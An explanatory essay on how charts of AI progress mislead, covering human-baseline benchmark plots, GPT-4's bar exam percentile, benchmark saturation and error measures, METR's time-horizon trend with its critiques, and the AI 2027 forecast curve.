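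The scale also has a ceiling, because no system can score above 100%. If the first score is 80% and the human baseline is 90%, a perfect system reaches +1. If the baseline is 95%, it reaches only +0.33. Lines that flatten a little above zero have usually come close to the maximum score, so the flattening doesn't show that AI levels off near human ability.

### "AI now beats humans at basic tasks"

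Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report that governments and journalists cite widely. In the 2024 edition, *Technical Performance* (2024) charted AI against human baselines on nine benchmarks, each of which the team had picked to represent a different task. *Nature* printed the chart that April under a headline that began "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", and reported that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed human performance" in tasks including competition-level mathematics.

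The first takeaway in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) was narrower: "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all." It named competition-level mathematics among the tasks on which AI still trailed. *Nature*'s sentence is compatible with this if "very nearly match" refers to the mathematics, but the headline has no such qualification. A page on the institute's site, *AI Now Beats Humans at Some Basic Tasks, Report Finds*, has almost the same headline but adds "some". The Index chapter, like *Nature*, also moved from test results to claims about abilities when it said that AI had come to "surpass human capabilities across a range of tasks".

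Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). Her main point was that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. She called such names "wishful mnemonics", since they record what a benchmark's creators hope it tests. She then gave four reasons why a high score can mislead:

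- The test questions may have been in the training data, and companies such as OpenAI don't publish enough for anyone to check.
- A system may rely on patterns from very similar questions instead of more general reasoning.
- It may use shortcuts. One system that identified skin cancers from photographs had learned to look for a ruler, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant growths.
- Scores may not predict performance in the real world in the way they do for people.

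Of Mitchell's points, only the one about names concerns the chart itself. Labelling the lines with the tests' names would largely fix this problem, which Our World in Data's version shares. The four reasons concern the benchmarks and would apply equally to a plain table of scores. Mitchell did not raise the choice of human baseline, although it determines whether a line is above or below the human mark.

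Later progress has weakened part of the case against the mathematics scores. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers, though it may have benefited from practice on similar problems, as human contestants do. Anyone who concluded from Mitchell's list that the mathematics scores were mostly an illusion was wrong, but Mitchell herself had called AI's progress "astounding" and never claimed that machines would stay behind.

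Her first reason still applies to other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real faults in software projects. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by OpenAI that scores on it increasingly reflect whether a model saw those projects in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often fail have automated tests that reject working solutions, which makes models look worse than they are.

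The fourth reason has held up best. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers of such projects would have rejected many AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests. The study covered 95 tasks and five language models, and adjusted for the maintainers' tendency to reject some of the original human fixes too. METR concludes that forecasters should treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. The problem probably goes well beyond software. A review of language-model benchmarks, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that only about 10% used real-world tasks.

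### The same comparison in 2026

The 2026 Index uses a simpler scale than the one in Kiela's figure. It shows the score of each year's best model on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline. The first system's score does not affect this scale, so a weak first system cannot create an apparent burst of progress. The human baseline matters as much as it does in Kiela's figure. A model that scores 92 is at 102% if people score 90 and at 97% if they score 95.

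Readers can easily mistake a percentage of the human baseline for a percentage of the test. On OSWorld, where AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, the best success rate rose to 66.3%, within six points of the human rate. On the Index's scale, that is about 92% of the human baseline. The same chapter reports that agents fail roughly one attempt in three. Both descriptions are correct, because people also fail more than a quarter of these tasks.

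The SWE-bench Verified result caused more confusion. The chapter says that performance "rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025", a few lines after explaining the scale. In the takeaways at the front of the full report, Stanford HAI words this as "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The Decoder (2026) reported a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent on the benchmark but left out the human baseline, so its readers would have thought that AI could now fix nearly every fault. A later chart in the chapter gives raw results for models using the same supporting software, and the top model solved 76.8% as of February 2026. The two figures are consistent only if the human baseline is itself near 80%, or if the first chart used a much higher score from another set-up.

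The starting figure also conflicts with the previous edition. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reported that AI systems solved 71.7% of SWE-bench problems in 2024. No human baseline can exceed 100%, so that score would be at least 71.7% of human level, yet the 2026 edition put 2024 at about 60%. The 2026 chart must have started from a lower score, and readers who compare the editions can't tell how much of the leap in 2025 comes from that change.

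The 100% line also stands for different people on different benchmarks. For graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the chapter uses the 81.2% scored by expert validators. For MMMU, which combines text with diagrams and other images, it uses the 88.6% scored by the best human expert. If the baseline were the average expert, AI's MMMU line would be higher. A model can also cross the 100% line by a tiny margin. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DailyAI gives the human baseline as 89.8%, and Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, about a quarter of a point higher.

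The choice of benchmarks also affects the impression the chart gives. The 2026 chart has eleven, most of which have reached or passed 100% of the human score. It omits ClockBench, described elsewhere in the chapter, which tests whether models can read the time from pictures of clock faces. In March 2026 the best model scored 50.6% and people about 90%, so a line for ClockBench would have stood at about 56% of the human score. Most people would consider telling the time a more basic task than competition mathematics. The Index does warn that its chart covers only tasks suited to structured testing and may not reflect what real-world use requires.

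### Percentiles and the missing comparison group

A percentile ranks a system among everyone who took the test, which seems to avoid the problem of choosing a baseline. In the most famous example, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. Its score was 298 out of 400, a comfortable pass. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

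In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez asked who those test takers were. A rank near the 90th percentile matched results from the February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below the general population of candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
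|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | not estimated |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. Compared with people who had qualified as lawyers or were about to, GPT-4 was roughly average overall and weak on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned how the essays had been graded, so the 298 is also less certain than it looks.

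The right row depends on the question. Readers who want to know whether GPT-4 could pass don't need a percentile. The last row is the closest to a comparison with practising lawyers, and it gives GPT-4 its lowest percentile. "Top 10% of test takers" was roughly accurate for February candidates, but OpenAI should have named that group, because most readers would have taken the phrase to mean everyone who sits the exam.

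Even a well-chosen group does not answer Mitchell's fourth objection. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) uses the same exam to explain it: a student who does well will probably make a competent lawyer, because the exam is designed to test skills that people need in legal practice. For a machine, that link between score and competence has to be established again. METR's time-horizon chart replaces human scores with the time people need for a task, which also depends on who the people are.

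### Saturation without a human baseline

The caption of the 2021 figure reads "Benchmark saturation over time". Kiela and colleagues used "saturation" to mean that AI systems were starting to surpass people. But a benchmark can keep separating good systems from better ones long after that. Vanessa Parli of the AI Index reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that the best score on the image test ImageNet had risen by only 0.1 percentage points in a year, to about 91%. On a test of questions about pictures, by contrast, the best system scored 84.3% and people about 80%, so AI had passed people but could still gain almost 16 points. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline in late 2024 with 87.7%, and the best score reached 93% in 2025. Epoch AI did not call the benchmark clearly saturated until May 2026, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*

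Akhtar and colleagues therefore leave human performance out of their definition. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They argue that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and that a benchmark can still rank models after they reach the human baseline.

Their index compares the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that gap:

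R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²).

When the gap is small relative to the uncertainty SE, R is near zero and the index is near 1. The uncertainty depends on the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n in its place, so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ].

They applied this to 60 text-based benchmarks. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to be sure.

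Using √n instead of the full n can greatly change the index. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. With √n, the uncertainty is about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the full n, the uncertainty is 0.4 points, R is about 4.9 and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. Their ranking therefore depends much less on this choice than the headline claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated does.

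The index also measures only how closely the top models bunch together. Akhtar and colleagues set the ceiling at the best score so far, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Five models that did equally badly would also produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation, which a new kind of model can end.

Even a low value may not last. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure, but its first version, the one o3 attempted, is now saturated.

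### A chart of faulty questions, misread

Some test questions are wrong, which limits the score a perfect system can get and can change how other systems rank. After an earlier team removed faulty questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. The 2026 Index warned readers of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". The rate of invalid questions was highest on GSM8K and lowest, at 2%, on the MMLU mathematics questions.

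These figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a way to find suspicious questions. If a test measures one ability, models that do well overall should also tend to get each question right. When strong models miss a question that weak ones answer correctly, the answer key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how badly they broke this pattern, and experts inspected the 50 worst in each. The figures are precision@50, the share of those 50 that turned out to be faulty. Because the 50 were chosen for looking suspicious, precision@50 measures how well the search works, not the error rate of the whole benchmark.

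The Index's chart correctly labels its vertical axis "Precision@50", but the text around it treats the values as rates for whole benchmarks. The values also seem to be wrong. One question in 50 is 2%, so every precision@50 must be an even percentage, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues report a maximum of 84%, which is 42 questions out of 50. The Index almost certainly plotted the number of faulty questions and added percent signs.

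The share of faulty questions in GSM8K depends on what counts as a fault. The earlier team had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or having the wrong answer in the key, and an expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, about 30% were invalid, but nearly all of those were invalid because of the grading software. In one case it accepted "$7" and marked "$7.00" wrong.

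Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a summary by the same researchers, gives GSM8K's error rate as "as high as 5%", or 88 questions, though 88 out of 997 is nearly 9%. Stanford University (2025) then misreported the 5% in a news story, which said the researchers had examined thousands of benchmarks and found up to one in twenty of them invalid. They had examined nine benchmarks, and the 5% referred to questions in GSM8K.

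## Converting success rates into hours of human work

A chart of test scores stops showing progress soon after AI overtakes people, because scores have a maximum. A scale based on how long tasks take people avoids this limit and can include both three-second tasks and ones that take months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used such a scale for METR's best-known chart. It shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from a few seconds to about an hour.

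The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage. It isn't the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter than the time a human needs.

### From test runs to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Ninety-seven came from HCAST and took people between a minute and about 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia took one minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. The other seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. A program scored every task.

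METR then worked out how long the tasks take people. Its staff timed the shortest ones, and paid professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the others. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for three successful attempts means multiplying the times and taking the cube root. Times of one, two and four hours give two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under test conditions. The RE-Bench tasks each counted as eight hours by design.

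Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer. Every run counted as a success or a failure. If a task gave partial scores, a run counted as a success when its score reached a level set by human performance.

For each model, METR fitted a curve that links a task's length to the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the probability is one half. A larger b makes success fall more sharply as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The fit gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own.

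OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how the formula works. METR's evaluation, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded, gave it a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures determine the slope. At 25 minutes the formula must give 0.8, so

(25/137)^b = 0.25, and b = log 4 / log(137/25) ≈ 0.81.

For an eight-hour task, or 480 minutes, it gives

1 / (1 + (480/137)^0.81) ≈ 0.27.

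GPT-5 would therefore have about a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 94% for a five-minute one.

The formula's success rates are averages over many tasks. It gives GPT-5 a 44% to 58% chance of success on any task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had results that varied from run to run only on the rest. You can't tell which group a task belongs to from its length alone.

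Finally, METR plotted the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line by least squares. The estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

The 50% success threshold was a framing choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but about 15 minutes at 80%. METR published charts for both thresholds, and their doubling times differed by one day. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculated each model's two horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

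Many jobs require far more than 80% reliability. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 28 seconds at 99% reliability, but the data can't support such a figure. In a later note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

### Whose hours the chart counts

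Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that the graph "cannot be saved", mainly because of how METR had timed people. METR recruited HCAST's 140 testers primarily through its employees' professional networks. The HCAST tasks on the chart had about three successful attempts each, many of them by the same people. Witkin thought it absurd to describe the results as how long the tasks take "humans".

A later analysis by METR (2026) found that 80% of times from single attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. On METR's figures, averaging three independent attempts would narrow the range for attempts to a factor of about 1.8.

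Averaging can't remove a bias that all the testers share, though. METR's testers were probably more skilled than the average engineer, which would make tasks look shorter, but they also knew less about each task than someone doing similar work in a regular job, which would make tasks look longer. METR also ignored failed attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter. Kwa defended the choice by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

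Witkin found the pay "bizarre". Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly. To counter this, anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest tester received a further bonus of the full rate times that average. Suppose the rate is $100 and the average time is four hours. Working an extra hour earns $100 and finishing first earns $400, so the extra hour pays only if it lowers the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. A tester who doesn't expect to finish first has little reason to hurry, unless more paid work is waiting. Witkin's concern is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how much the pay scheme slowed people down.

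The largest number in the critique comes from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from METR's internal software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models performed as the contractors' times would have predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Dividing GPT-5's horizon by 5 would reduce it to 27 minutes, and dividing it by 18 would reduce it to less than 8.

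That correction is too large to apply to the whole chart. The maintainers already knew the code, whereas METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so an expert would have a smaller advantage on them. But METR agrees with Witkin about the direction of the error. It says on its chart page that the lengths are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Reading the vertical axis as an experienced employee's hours is therefore a mistake, and the word "humans" in METR's publicity made it easier to make.

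### Separating the level from the slope

If every task length were overestimated by the same factor, correcting it would move the whole line down and leave the doubling time unchanged, as with the estimates of training compute. A fivefold error is about 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling the chart would show models reaching each horizon 16 months too early. An 18-fold error would make that 29 months. This is the usual defence of the chart. Kwa considers the slope the most important result and the exact horizon of any one model much less important.

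Witkin replied that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers, but nobody can save much time on a task that takes a minute. The horizons for later models would then be too high by a larger factor than those for earlier ones, and true progress would be slower than the chart shows.

An error in the time horizons distorts the growth rate more over a short period than over a long one. Six years at 212 days per doubling contain about 10.3 doublings. If the newest horizon were five times too long and the oldest were correct, there would be 8 doublings, or one every nine months. Growth would be slower but still exponential over a very wide range. For models released since the start of 2024, METR's first set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.3 doublings a year. If the same error arose within one year, only one doubling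 would remain. Kwa wrote that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, had pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks had no human times.

One piece of Witkin's evidence suggests that growth was faster than the chart shows. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A fixed amount of extra time like this inflates the measured length of short tasks by a larger percentage than that of long ones. Correcting for it would lower the earlier horizons by the largest percentage and make the line steeper.

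In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested these concerns with METR's data. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the researchers' guesses, and recalculated both the horizons and the trend. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

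- Uncertainty about the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, and asked METR for it. If METR had assigned tasks this way, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

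The selection of tasks has affected the slope more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. With the slope calculated above, GPT-5's chance of success on an eight-hour task would rise from 27% to 34%, although the model hadn't changed. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

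For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time remained 196 days. But METR hadn't retested the earliest models, so both lines began with the same three points. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions, and concludes that the versions aren't independent replications. The agreement supports METR's calculations, but it is weaker evidence that other software tasks would produce the same trend.

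A stable slope in past data also doesn't determine the curve's future shape. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the expanded data. The models describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Tidy tasks and public answers

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real work. A program scores the tasks, no other AI agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment usually doesn't change while the model works. To measure the effect of such differences, the team checked each task of a minute or longer for 16 features that make work "messy". The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

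Models did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict, with success rates falling by about 8 percentage points for each additional messy feature. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argued that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are closer to what software engineers do. Kwa and colleagues pointed to the rate of improvement, noting that success on tasks shorter than an hour had risen by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

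So messiness seems to lower success rates without slowing their improvement over time, at least in the range that METR could test. Writing a research paper is much messier than the tasks in that range. At 8 percentage points per messy feature, even a paper with 9 such features would lower a model's success rate by nearly 50 points compared with the average task, but this estimate extrapolates beyond the messiest task in the data.

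The subject of the work can matter even more. In follow-up research, METR found horizons of similar length in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. The trends in the other fields also looked exponential, which METR's supporters cite as independent confirmation. Witkin replied in Transformer that the confirmation wasn't independent, because people had guessed many of the task lengths in those fields too and AI companies were training their models for all of these benchmarks. Task length also doesn't always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate, a result that Kwa noted but could not explain.

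Models may also have seen some of the answers. HCAST's creators acknowledged that about 34% of its tasks had public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. In eleven of those 35, the tasks had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but their solutions were not. Memorised answers would raise the success rate on only some tasks, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

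METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks in the expanded set that it counts as public. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised those from RE-Bench.

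The check makes it unlikely that leaked answers created the trend, but it doesn't address all of Witkin's concerns. METR removed 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the expanded set, or 18%, about half the share that the HCAST paper reported as having public solutions. Models can also score higher without having seen any answers. According to HCAST's published descriptions, many of the tasks lasting a few hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. If a company trains its models on similar tasks, for whatever reason, they will improve more on the chart than at other work.

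### Too few long tasks

The original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of most leading 2025 models fell, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's result. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

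The expanded set raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of those. Models soon approached the limit of what the set could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

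These intervals are wide, but they account for only some of the uncertainty. To calculate them, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, and fits the curve again each time. This shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set and on luck in the runs. The human times stay fixed throughout, as Witkin pointed out, and so does the formula. METR later estimated the main effects on the 50% horizon:

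| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5% to 10% either way for others | No |
| Noise in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | No |

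Random errors in the recorded task lengths push the best models' horizons up, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose length METR overestimated. When METR corrected for this and also left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, about the bottom of the published interval. METR found that estimates generally stayed within the published intervals under reasonable changes to the analysis. Most of these changes lowered the estimates for recent models, so the published figures for those models are more likely too high than too low.

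The formula can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Strong models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to these failures, so they make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which can lengthen the horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

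METR also found an error in its calculations. Its program included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR corrected the chart, recorded the change in the page's list of updates and published an explanation of the error.

### Where longer doesn't mean harder

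METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with task length. METR's assumption was close to correct for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

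Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's axis. The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their method also predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures.

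Repeated runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, so running a model eight times on one task is a poor substitute for running it on eight different tasks. If runs were independent, a model would get the same result in every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time, which fits the pattern of GPT-5 always succeeding on some tasks and never on others.

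Nguyen and Fithian make clear that none of this challenges the exponential trend. Their statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, a plot of those scores against release dates was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks even where the hours on the axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian warned that the pattern in the existing tasks may not hold beyond 30 hours, so longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

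### METR's new tasks

METR released its own revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

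Newsroom America also wrote that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months, but it had shown one about every seven months. METR had reported faster growth before this revision, but only for recent models. In January, it used its expanded set to estimate a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

METR also tried to measure work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. On another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

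Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR's staff rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. But these ratings are people's judgments about a small number of tasks, and they don't include a length in hours. Matt Putz, one of the revision's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

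## Extending the line: forecast charts and AI 2027

METR's chart stops at its newest model, but forecasters have extended it and similar charts years beyond the data. An early example is the chart of "effective compute" in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become. A model trained with ten times the operations, using methods three times as efficient, has 30 times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner plotted this quantity from 2018 to 2028 on a logarithmic axis. A second scale on the right compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The line reaches the level of an automated AI researcher or engineer by about 2027.

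The left-hand scale rests on estimates of varying quality. Outsiders could work out the compute for GPT-2 and GPT-3 from published details, but OpenAI kept the figure for GPT-4 secret. The allowance for better algorithms came from studies of how much less compute newer methods need to match an older score. Nobody measured the right-hand scale, which has no unit or test. AI systems also don't develop in the order that children do. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, while its successor GPT-4o solved 5% of a set of puzzles that most people find easy.

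Aschenbrenner called the estimates rough and wrote that the forecast required only a belief in straight lines on a graph. But the straight line is on the left-hand scale, and the automated researcher is on the right-hand one. To connect them, the reader must also believe that the multiplication of compute that took AI from preschool to high school will take it from high school to a research job. The forecast now looks better than this argument for it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work under human supervision, by the company's own estimate.

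### The AI 2027 graph

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, accompanied by five research appendices and the code for a set of simulations. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

A side note in AI 2027 explains why it forecast a "superhuman coder" in early 2027, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost. The note's graph plots METR's time horizons at 80% success and extends a curve through them into the future. The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis, so the growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. By March 2027 the curve reaches tasks that would take a skilled person years.

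*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published that June by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, described two problems with the plotted data. The first was an error: the newest point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was at 30 minutes instead of 15. It was also at the end of the series, where a point has the most influence on how the trend looks. The second was a framing choice. The chart left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on the grounds that their horizons were too short to be meaningful. That choice is hard to defend, because GPT-3's horizon was two seconds and the chart kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only eight. With the early points restored, the curve fits worse. Later versions of the chart fixed both problems, but the original was still on the website when titotal wrote.

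The curve itself misled readers more. Most would have taken it for the output of the authors' forecasting model, and Scott Alexander, a co-author, called it "AI 2027's prediction". Lifland later explained that it came from a simplified formula in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. He chose 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story. The actual model used 10% and separately accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which the formula's higher figure only crudely approximated.

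The curve also didn't show when the authors thought a superhuman coder would most likely arrive. Kokotajlo recalled that his median forecast was 2027 early in the writing and 2028 by the end, and that Lifland's was around 2032. The scenario's first footnote did say that their medians were somewhat later than the story's dates. But the graph can't serve as evidence for a March 2027 arrival, because the authors used that date to draw it.

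### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 15% less. The time needed for all the doublings together is

d + 0.85d + 0.85²d + 0.85³d + … = d / (1 − 0.85) = d / 0.15 ≈ 6.7d.

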